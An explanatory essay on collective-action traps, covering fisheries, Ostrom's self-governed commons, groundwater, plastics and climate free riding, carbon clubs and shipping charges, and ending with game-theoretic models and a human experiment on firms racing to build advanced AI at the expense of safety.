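From the 1970s, coastal states claimed control of the waters up to 200 nautical miles from their shores. A state that controls a whole stock keeps the full $1,500, so it has a reason to limit the catch. Each crew still gets back only $15, so the state has to watch the crews and punish cheating. How the state divides the catch also matters. Off Alaska, officials limited the total catch of halibut but let boats compete for it, and by the early 1990s the crews were landing a year's catch in two or three days. In 1995 the government gave each boat owner a fixed share of the catch, and the season lengthened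 to about eight months.

A country can overfish even when it controls the fishing grounds. Canada had authority over most of the cod grounds off Newfoundland from 1977, but its scientists overestimated the stock and its ministers set high catch limits. By 1992 so few cod remained that the government closed the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) counts a stock as overfished when its total weight is less than 80% of the level that would support the largest sustainable catch, according to Down To Earth's *UNOC3* (2025). By that measure, 37.6% of stocks are overfished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026), up from 35.5% in FAO's 2025 review, as World Fishing reports. Part of the rise may come from changes in measurement, because the latest report uses a new method and covers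 more stocks, according to the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC, 2026), which certifies fisheries. Sustainable stocks still supplied 72.6% of the fish landed from assessed stocks, because larger stocks tend to be better managed.

The share of stocks fished sustainably varies widely by region. Atieno (2025) reports that more than 85% of stocks are sustainably fished off the Pacific coast of the US and Canada and around Australia and New Zealand, while over half are overfished off northwest Africa. An FAO official quoted by Mongabay blames poor management more than illegal fishing.

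Ritchie also credits fish farms, which now supply most of the fish people eat, according to UN News' *Global fish production hits new high, but climate threats loom* (2026). She notes that the wild catch has barely grown in a decade, although demand has grown. But a flat catch can also mean that the sea can't supply more, and DevelopmentAid's *SOFIA 2026* (2026) cites ecological limits as well as good management. Farmed fish probably lower the price of wild fish, but if a ton sold for $700 instead of $1,000, a crew would still gain far more by landing it than by leaving it in the sea. Farmed fish are also traded worldwide, so they can't explain why stocks do so much better off New Zealand than off Mauritania.

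### Commons governed by their users

Quotas and permits both depend on a state. The communities that Elinor Ostrom described in *Governing the Commons* (1990) protected a shared resource without handing it to the state or dividing it into private property. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily count cows, and the official who fined offenders kept half of each fine.

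In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about 100 fishers used to fight over the best places to set their nets. During the 1970s they worked out a rota. Each September they drew lots for named spots, and every boat then moved along by one spot a day. A crew whose turn had come for a good spot would be there to chase off intruders, so enforcement took almost no extra effort. The rota ended the fights, though it did not limit how much fish the boats caught.

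Ostrom compared long-lasting arrangements like these with others that had failed, and derived eight design principles:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most users can take part in changing the rules.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
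6. Users have a cheap, quick way to settle disputes.
7. The government lets users make their own rules.
8. Larger systems are built up from smaller ones, each with its own rules.

Small first penalties make sense because people break rules by accident or in a bad year, and harsh treatment could turn an honest user against the system. Monitoring matters because most users will limit their own use if they believe others are doing the same, and regular checks sustain that belief. So the principles work partly by penalizing violations and partly by turning a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt.

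These arrangements usually need users who depend on the resource, expect to stay, can see its condition, and have some trust in each other. Outsiders must also be few enough to keep out. Ostrom chose many of her cases because they had lasted, so they show that self-government is possible but not how often it succeeds. Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found good support for her design principles, although most of those studies also dealt with small communities.

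### Groundwater, the high seas and plastics

Ostrom began by studying groundwater. In the 1940s hundreds of cities, companies and farms near Los Angeles were pumping so much from one basin that seawater was seeping in. They negotiated an agreement to pump less, which would bind them only once the owners of about 80% of the pumping rights had signed. A court backed the agreement, and an official published how much each party pumped.

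Few places have brought groundwater pumping under control. India has more than 20 million wells, most of them without meters, and several states give farmers free or very cheap electricity for pumping, so farmers save little or nothing by pumping less. In 2024 Scott Jasechko and colleagues reported, from measurements in about 170,000 wells, that the decline in water levels had sped up over four decades in 30% of the world's regional aquifers. They also found aquifers where levels had recovered, sometimes after governments restricted pumping or brought in water from elsewhere. California passed a law in 2014 that requires local agencies to balance pumping with supply, but gives them until the early 2040s to do so.

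On the high seas, beyond the 200-mile limit, no state owns the fish. In the earlier example, if 20 national fleets share a stock, a fleet that leaves a ton in the water gets back $75 of the $1,500. Regional organisations set quotas, but many let a member formally object to a quota and ignore it, and owners can register their ships in more lenient countries. Over half of the stocks of far-ranging sharks are overexploited, according to Down To Earth. Valuable species do better. Fishing countries cut the 2010 quota for Atlantic bluefin tuna by more than a third while Monaco was proposing to ban international trade in it, and the stock recovered. A treaty on high seas wildlife, in force since January 2026, lets members create protected areas but leaves fishing quotas to the regional organisations.

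Governments have been negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution since 2022. About 100 countries want to limit how much plastic the world makes. Oil-producing states, which supply the raw material, want the treaty to deal only with waste. Talks in South Korea in 2024 and in Geneva in August 2025 both ended without a deal, and a short session in February 2026 did little more than elect a new chair. The oil producers would rather sell plastic than have everybody make less of it, so they are not in a trap. Because the talks work by consensus, these producers can block a text that most other countries would accept. The countries that want limits could sign their own treaty and restrict trade with outsiders, as the ozone treaty did. But plastic is in so many goods that these restrictions would be far more expensive to carry out, and so less credible as a threat.

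### Whether growth creates new traps

These problems are mostly recent. Nobody could empty an aquifer before powered pumps, and CFCs and most plastics are twentieth-century inventions. *Evolution of the polycrisis* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) argues that this pattern is general, with a useful innovation spreading, people coming to depend on it, and the harm appearing when it is hard to go back. Its main example is antibiotics, which hospitals and farms rely on but which become less effective with use. The paper lists 14 such traps, including arms races and automation that no longer serves human needs, and judges that 12 may be at an advanced stage and 10 are getting worse.

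These counts deserve little weight. They come from workshops at one research centre, three of the researchers made most of the assessments, and the group describes the work as a first step. The researchers also counted problems that are not Moloch-style traps, such as city dwellers losing touch with nature. Still, growth can create a trap where none existed, because new technology can increase the harm that each party does and the number of people it reaches. Growth also pays for the scientists, patrol boats and monitors that control such traps, which probably helps explain why fish stocks are healthiest off rich countries.

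### What separates the successes from the failures

| Case | Who had to accept the rule | Can others see a breach? | Cheap substitute | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Governments, with a few large CFC makers | Usually, from air measurements | Yes | Loss of trade |
| US sulphur dioxide | One government | Yes, from monitors on chimneys | Yes, low-sulphur coal | $2,000 a ton |
| Well-managed national fisheries | One government | Mostly, from inspections and landing records | Partly, farmed fish | Fines or loss of quota |
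| Törbel's pasture | One village | Yes | No | Fines |
| Groundwater in most dry regions | Thousands of farmers or more | Rarely | Seldom | Rare |
| High seas fishing | Dozens of states | With difficulty | Partly, farmed fish | Weak |
| Plastics | Nearly every state | No agreed checks | For some uses | None agreed |

Each success had a penalty and a way to detect breaches. A cheap substitute makes agreement much easier, but Törbel managed without one. The number of parties that have to accept a rule matters more than the number that have to obey it. For example, the sulphur cap covered about 3,200 generating units, but Congress could impose it on all of them at once. Seven cases are too few to prove any of this, and the features aren't independent, because governments find it easier to agree on penalties when a substitute has made compliance cheap.

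Having time to learn from damage also matters. Thirteen years passed between Rowland and Molina's warning and the Montreal Protocol, and for most of that time governments disagreed about whether the danger was real. The delay was survivable because ozone loss builds up gradually and the atmosphere can repair it. The fishers of Alanya needed about ten years of trial and error to perfect their rota, and a bad season led only to some lost fish and some fights. Canada found out that it had overestimated its cod only after most of them were gone, and the stock has still not fully recovered more than 30 years later. Damage to some aquifers is permanent, because when people pump out too much water, the ground above can sink and squeeze shut the spaces that held it.

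## Climate change and the problem of free riding

The United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country joined in. Cuts to carbon dioxide are harder to agree on. Suppose a tonne of it does $200 of damage worldwide, split equally among ten countries, so that each bears $20. A cut that costs $50 a tonne is worth making for the world, but a country that makes it alone loses $30. This meets the trap condition, since 20 < 50 < 200. If all ten countries cut a tonne, each pays $50, avoids $200 of damage and comes out $150 ahead. A country that does nothing while the other nine cut is a free rider, and it comes out $180 ahead because it benefits from their cuts without paying for its own.

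Most countries have even less reason to act, because few are large enough to bear a tenth of the damage. A country that bears 0.5% of it saves $1 by cutting a tonne of emissions.

Free riders may still cut some emissions, however. Suppose each of the ten countries emits 100 tonnes, the first tonne costs almost nothing to avoid, and each further tonne costs $4 more than the one before. A country acting alone would cut 5 tonnes, stopping when the next would cost $20. If all ten acted in their joint interest, each would cut 50 tonnes, stopping when the next would cost $200.

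The economist William Nordhaus, in The New York Review of Books, says he thinks free riding is the fundamental reason for slow progress on climate change. He thinks the usual explanations each play a part too, such as public ignorance, lobbying by coal and oil companies, and the long delay between paying for emissions cuts and benefiting from them.

### When clean energy costs less

Free riding stops being a problem for any emissions cut that costs a country less than the damage it avoids at home. A coal plant emits roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If power from a new coal plant costs $60 a megawatt-hour and solar power costs $43, choosing solar saves $17 for every tonne avoided, so even a government that cared nothing about the climate would choose it.

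The same solar farm compares less well with an existing coal plant. The owner has already paid to build the plant, so solar competes only with the cost of fuel and upkeep, perhaps $30. Replacing the plant then costs $13 a tonne. A country that bears a tenth of the damage would still gain from doing so, but one that bears a hundredth would not. If the country also needs power after dark, and batteries raise the cost of solar to $110, replacing a new coal plant costs $50 a tonne and the incentive to free ride returns.

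Local air pollution can change the result again. If the plant's smoke does $40 of harm to people nearby for each tonne of carbon dioxide, the cut that costs $50 brings the country $60 of benefits, so the country gains from it even if no other country acts.

The $43 is the International Renewable Energy Agency's figure for the average cost of a megawatt-hour from new large solar plants in 2024, about 90% less than in 2010. BloombergNEF, a research company, put the average lithium-ion battery pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2025, also down more than 90% since 2010. The price of solar panels has dropped by about a fifth each time the world's total production has doubled, so somebody had to buy the expensive early ones for prices to fall. German electricity customers paid for many of them from 2000 onwards, before China's subsidised factories took over.

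The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that clean technology is advancing quickly only where it already makes economic sense, or nearly does. This is true of solar power, batteries and electric cars, and the commission expects electric cars to make up more than a quarter of new car sales in 2026. Renew sources produced 33.8% of the world's electricity in 2025, overtaking coal for the first time, according to UN figures reported in Yeniçağ's *BM 2026 İklim Raporu* (2026). Steel, cement, aviation and shipping are much further behind, and the commission thinks heavy industry needs carbon prices and other support. It also says that most new infrastructure in many regions is already clean, so the remaining problem there is old plants, above all coal plants in Asia.

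### Emissions, pledges and carbon prices in 2026

The Global Carbon Project, a network of researchers, expects carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement to fall by about 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. This would be the first annual fall since 2020, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026). Most of the fall comes from the war in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which made oil expensive, so it is weak evidence that countries are restraining their emissions. The estimate is uncertain enough that emissions may instead rise slightly. With deforestation and peat fires included, the total would reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

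The longer trend is more informative. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. Solar, wind and electric vehicles now prevent about two thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise add. Cheap technology has therefore nearly stopped emissions from growing, but it hasn't yet produced a lasting decline.

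The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' pledges with what their climate goal requires. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports UNEP's estimate that total greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. Warming will pass 1.5°C whatever governments do now. To keep the excess as small as possible and have an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100, they would have to cut emissions 45% by 2035, but their pledges add up to cuts of 11% to 15%. UNEP expects about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges. A year earlier, it expected 2.3°C to 2.5°C if countries kept their pledges, according to Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025).

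Part of the change is due to the United States, which left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) reports that the country had promised to cut emissions by 61% from their 2005 level by 2035, but had managed only 17% when it abandoned the target. UNEP has stopped counting the American pledge, which makes the gap between pledges and policies look smaller even though no government has done more. Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* reports that US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, as electricity demand grew and coal power recovered.

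Carbon pricing, the climate version of Pigou's tax, has spread. Governments now run 87 carbon taxes and permit markets, which cover just over 29% of the world's emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne, according to The Corner's *29% of global CO2 emissions now covered by carbon pricing mechanisms* (2026). At that price a firm will make the $13 cut but not the $50 one. The schemes raised $107 billion in 2025. That is only about $6 per tonne covered, largely because governments give many permits away.

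### Whether free riding is the real obstacle

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue that free riding explains much less of climate policy than most scholars assume. They reason that if it drove policy, governments would make their own emissions cuts depend on other countries' cuts, and would do little without a treaty to restrain free riders. They found little sign of either pattern in statistics, archives and interviews with policymakers. In their account, governments adopt climate policies whatever other countries do, with or without a treaty.

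Governments have often acted on climate change without assurance that others would do the same. Finland and Sweden began taxing carbon in 1990 and 1991, before the first UN climate treaty. The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005, four years after President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for rich countries. When President Trump announced in 2017 that the US would leave the Paris Agreement, no other country followed.

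Aklin and Mildenberger think that climate policy depends on who wins and who loses inside each country. The new solar farm that saves $17 a tonne might bring electricity customers a $42 gain and a coal company and its miners a $25 loss. If the company and its miners organise better than millions of customers, as Olson's theory predicts, the country rejects a cut that would have made it richer, and no treaty against free riding would have helped. Well-organised firms can also push through a cut that profits them but costs the country money.

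American policy fits this account well. The US joined the Paris Agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. These reversals followed changes in which party, and therefore which industries, had influence in Washington. Over those ten years, the country's share of the damage from climate change barely moved, and other countries' policies didn't swing back and forth.

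Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, dispute the argument. The example of the ten countries shows one weakness in it. Each country cuts 5 tonnes for its own benefit, whether its neighbours cut nothing or 50. Modest policies that ignore what others do are therefore what we should expect from free riding. If anything, a free rider should do less when others do more, because their cuts make its own less urgent. Governments that match each other's cuts have begun to overcome the free-riding problem.

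Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, reply that the evidence for free riding is still missing. They have a point, since a theory that fits both action and inaction needs some other test. One test is whether larger countries, which gain more from their own cuts, do more to reduce emissions. Sweden bears perhaps 0.5% of the damage, so on the figures above it should stop at cuts costing $1 a tonne, yet its carbon tax is well over $100. Free riding alone can't explain that tax, or why the US, with far more to gain from its own cuts, has no national carbon price.

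Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, finds that countries' climate efforts tend to rise together over time. If countries were only free riding, each should do less as others did more. Melnick argues that governments learn from one another whether green policies are worthwhile, so some follow early movers while others still free ride. But the correlation could have other causes, such as cheaper solar panels, which would encourage every country at once.

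In *Catalytic cooperation*, Hale (2018) also rejects the usual comparison with an overgrazed common. He emphasises that early action can make later action easier for others, as German subsidies did for solar power. On this view, an agreement should first help willing countries to start, and punishing unwilling ones matters less.

Survey evidence is mixed on whether concern about free riding shapes public support for climate policy. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, by Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, reports experiments in ten large emitting countries. A foreign government's pledge raised support for ambitious policy if it was unconditional, but not if it depended on other countries acting. But in a survey of 604 Germans and Americans described in *The social dilemma of climate policy*, even people who worried about the climate were reluctant to back a policy at home if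 they thought people in the other country opposed it. This is a correlation, and it may arise because people assume that foreigners think as they do.

Sweden's tax suggests how the two explanations fit together. Drivers and households paid the full rate, but manufacturers paid a reduced one until 2018 because the government feared losing factories to countries without a tax. Most climate policy seems to depend on who gains and loses at home, even for many emissions cuts that would pay for themselves. Other countries' actions matter more when a cut is expensive and the product is traded internationally, as with steel.

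The UN climate conference held in Antalya in November 2026 was mostly a fight between winners and losers. It ended without an overall agreement for the first time since Copenhagen in 2009, according to Centrum.cz's *Klimatická konference COP31 ztroskotala. Shodu ve třech oblastech ale přece jen přinesla*. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected a final text that left out fossil fuels but promoted carbon capture. Separate talks on cutting emissions also failed. Saudi Arabia and Russia objected, according to an Indian think tank quoted in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

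Oil exporters would lose from a successful agreement, as in the plastics talks. But Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* cites sources among the Turkish hosts who gave a different account of the last hours, saying that Saudi Arabia had accepted a mention of fossil fuels and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade. The practical loss is probably small, because the text would not have been binding. Delegates did settle 36 narrower items, including rules for international carbon markets.

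### Climate clubs

In *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (Foreign Affairs, 2020), Nordhaus argues that the Kyoto and Paris agreements failed because they were voluntary. He therefore proposes a club whose members would adopt an agreed minimum carbon price and put a tariff on imports from countries outside the club. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with non-members, but Nordhaus's tariff would apply at the same rate to everything they export to members, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making it.

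The ten-country example shows what the tariff has to achieve. For a given carbon price, the table shows how much each country would gain, compared with no agreement, if all ten adopted it, and how much more one country would gain by staying out while the other nine adopted it.

| Agreed carbon price | Tonnes each member cuts | Gain per country if all join | Extra gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
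| $20 | 5 | $0 | $0 |
| $50 | 12.5 | $1,238 | $113 |
| $100 | 25 | $2,800 | $800 |
| $200 | 50 | $4,050 | $4,050 |

A tariff keeps the club together if it costs an outsider more than the amount in the last column. At a carbon price of $50, a penalty of $113 protects a gain eleven times as large. At $200, the price that would be best for all ten countries, the penalty has to be 36 times as high. The temptation to stay outside grows this fast because the last tonnes are the most expensive to cut, and an outsider avoids cutting them.

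Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, found much the same in a simulation of 15 regions with realistic costs and trade. Without a tariff on non-members, the only stable coalitions made minimal emissions cuts, but a small tariff sustained a large coalition that made substantial cuts. Tariffs of a few percent worked well at carbon prices around $25 a tonne, but at $100 even a 10% tariff did not get every region to join. A club with tariffs could therefore probably deliver much more than voluntary pledges, though not the full reduction that a damage estimate of $200 a tonne would justify.

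The result also depends on outsiders accepting the tariff without retaliating. Nordhaus proposes changing trade law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation. The US, China and India would all have to agree to that change, or at least tolerate it, and any of them could be an outsider facing the tariff.

### Europe's border charge

The nearest thing to a club tariff so far is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which took full legal effect in January 2026. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the carbon released in making these goods, at the price European producers pay for permits. If that price is €75 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and making a tonne of foreign steel releases two tonnes, the full charge is €150 per tonne of steel. The EU is phasing in the charge until 2034 as it withdraws its own producers'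 free permits, so importers pay much less at first.

The charge removes the price advantage that foreign steelmakers have over European ones when they pay nothing for carbon. It also gives other governments a reason to price carbon themselves, because the EU deducts any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. Turkey can collect the €150 from its own steelmakers or let the EU collect it. The global minimum tax on companies gives low-tax countries a similar choice.

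But the charge is much weaker than Nordhaus's tariff. A country with no carbon price can still sell cars, clothes and software to Europe without paying it. A steelmaker that exports a tenth of its output can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without changing its total emissions. And since the EU designed the charge mainly to protect its own industry and climate policy, it can succeed even if no other country joins.

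There are some signs that other governments have responded to the EU's border charge. *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record $107bln in 2025* (Twidale, 2026) reports that India, Japan, Mauritania, Serbia and Vietnam have recently introduced carbon taxes or permit markets, and that Brazil and Turkey are preparing theirs. Serbia and Turkey sell a lot of steel to the EU, so the charge is a likely motive there, but Japan had been planning its market for years for its own reasons. India and Russia have already denounced the charge as protectionism. We can't fairly judge its effect until it is large enough to hurt and it is clear whether these countries set prices anywhere near Europe's.

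### The shipping deal

Shipping, which produces nearly 3% of the world's greenhouse gases, looks like a good candidate for a single worldwide rule. Owners can switch registries, as fishing fleets do, so a state that taxed only its own ships would soon lose some of them. In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, voted 63 to 16 for a plan to charge ships for emissions above a limit that would tighten over time. *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* (Schuler, 2025) puts the expected revenue at up to $15 billion a year. The International Chamber of Shipping, the main industry body, also wanted a global rule, which suggests that competition keeps many owners from buying cleaner fuel.

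The plan was due for final adoption at a meeting in October 2025. Before and during the meeting, the US threatened the plan's supporters with tariffs, sanctions and visa restrictions. Members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstaining, to postpone the decision for a year. Some opponents had interests of their own. According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025), they included Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, which sell oil, and Liberia, which has one of the largest ship registries.

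Support recovered somewhat over the following year. Observers at a session in September 2026 thought at least two thirds of the states favoured a central charge, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). But the talks again ended without a decision on 4 December 2026. The US rejects any worldwide carbon charge and proposes voluntary rewards for fuels it considers cleaner, including liquefied natural gas. Members will try again in April 2027, and MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that no charge can now start before 2029.

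Even then, a majority might not be enough, because states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn an IMO vote by objecting in writing. The American threats are also bad news for climate clubs. Nordhaus wanted large economies to use tariffs against countries that refuse to price carbon, but here the largest economy threatened to use them against countries that agreed to doing so.

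## Models and experiments on an AI race

Governments negotiating over the climate can measure emissions and roughly estimate the harm. Nobody can make similar estimates for a disaster caused by AI far more capable than today's, so researchers study the race to build such AI mainly through mathematical models. These models can show what would make a race more or less dangerous, but not how large the danger is.

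### Giving up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

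Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. That is enough for the weakest possible team to catch up with the strongest if µ is 1, but it barely helps if µ is 10.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and e is 0.5. If the stronger team took full precautions, the weaker one could win with a safety level just under 0.7, and it would prefer that to letting its rival succeed. So the stronger team cuts its safety level to 0.6. The weaker team could now win only by going below 0.3, which would give it at most a 30% chance of a success worth 1. Letting the stronger team win gives it a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is just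 as good. The stronger team therefore wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

Both teams would do better if both took full precautions. The stronger team would still win, and its payoff would be 1 instead of 0.6, while the weaker team's would be 0.5 instead of 0.3. But if e were 1, the weaker team would get nothing either way, so it would have no reason to agree to a truce.

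The table shows the risk of disaster in several cases, calculated from the solutions of Armstrong and colleagues. Each figure is an average over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
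| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More hostility between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With hostility (e) at 0.5 and the relative importance of skill (µ) at 5, the risk is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

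The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that secrecy about capabilities may sometimes help, although it also makes trust harder to build.

In the model, each team chooses only once and can't respond to what the others do, and no team can decide against building the AI. Precautions also always slow a team down, whereas in practice some safety work makes an AI more reliable and easier to sell.

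### Racing for a prize with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of intellectual work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which slows it down but makes catastrophe less likely if it wins. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

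In the model, each firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway.

For example, suppose winning is worth 100 to a firm, and a catastrophe is worth −300 to it, whoever causes it. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, trying to win is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300, or 60. If competition raises the risk to 40%, winning is worth −60, so the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a rival's victory at the same risk would be worth −120, so the firm still tries to win. The value of winning falls to zero at a risk of 25%, and the critical market size is the number of firms at which the risk reaches that level.

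According to a summary of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, this helps explain why some company leaders warn about advanced AI while hurrying to build it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar result in a model of when rivals deploy AGI. A worse potential catastrophe doesn't deter them and even widens the range of conditions in which they deploy AGI at a loss to society.

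In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the market is below the critical size, but more dangerous if the market is above it. One possible explanation is that firms care about when AGI arrives. A firm that expects to gain from AGI wants it soon. If every firm has plenty of resources, AGI will come soon anyway, so the firm can spend more on safety. A firm that expects to lose from AGI wants to delay it, but when its rivals are well funded, holding back delays AGI very little, so it may as well try to win.

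Proposed limits on computing power would delay AGI and make it safer in a crowded race. In a race between a few firms, they would still delay AGI, but the firms might spend less on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests reducing the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Mergers would reduce the number, but they would also give the remaining firms more market power.

Two other policies work by changing what rivals expect. If a firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors have less reason to hurry. A public project that put safety first could have a similar effect, and might also win the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that these policies help under some conditions. Nobody has measured the critical market size for real AI companies, so a government can't yet tell from the model whether to restrict their computing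 power or subsidise it.

### Whether rivals can slow down together

In these models, a developer that holds back mostly just lets a rival win. Rivals may do better if they can watch each other and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. There is no danger until one firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster could at any time end both firms' profits for good, and pausing removes the danger only once safety research catches up.

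Suppose two equally advanced firms would each see profits grow 20% a year at full speed, but only 10% if they slowed down to keep pace with safety research, which moves half as fast. Racing adds 10 percentage points of growth, so if the risk of disaster is below about 10% a year, both firms prefer both racing to both slowing down, which makes their situation a deadlock rather than a trap.

At higher levels of risk, both firms would gain by pacing, but they may still race. Fudenberg and Koh find an intermediate range of risk in which either racing or pacing can be stable, depending on what the firms expect of one another. Permanent racing stops being stable only when the risk is higher still. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour pacing.

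This is more hopeful than *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where greater danger is no deterrent. The results probably differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can pause without giving up the race. If one speeds up, the other can too, and the prospect of racing again gives both a reason to hold back.

In an earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops developing AI cannot start again. The danger comes from developing AI and ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, the race always ends at some point. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see it stop and will then do better by stopping too.

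If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, a firm that stops may face a long period in which its rival keeps racing, taking its customers and risking disaster. Both firms may then race forever, which makes disaster certain. Fast enough monitoring prevents this, although the firms still go a little too far because each would rather stop second.

The outcome also depends on trust. If each firm suspects strongly enough that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, they race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. In that case, faster monitoring can do harm because a firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Even faster monitoring can solve this, because a firm that stops first then loses little before its rival follows.

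Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, because a company that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. Fudenberg and Koh find that a different kind of information helps, because a company that sees a rival has slowed down has a reason to slow down too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds that pacing is harder when companies can hide their newest models, because a company that cheats can build a longer lead before anyone responds. An inspection that shows whether a company has paused may also reveal how advanced it is, so inspectors may have to keep some of what they learn secret.

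### People in a race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

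The player who got further won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they tied. In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

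These rules create a strong trap when the maximum risk is 60%. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and averages about 103 points, but if both always choose unsafe, they average only about 27 each. When the maximum risk is 10%, two players who always choose unsafe average about 61 each, slightly more than if both play safe, so there is hardly any trap.

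The results didn't support the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had announced in advance. Participants chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their willingness to take risks, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices either.

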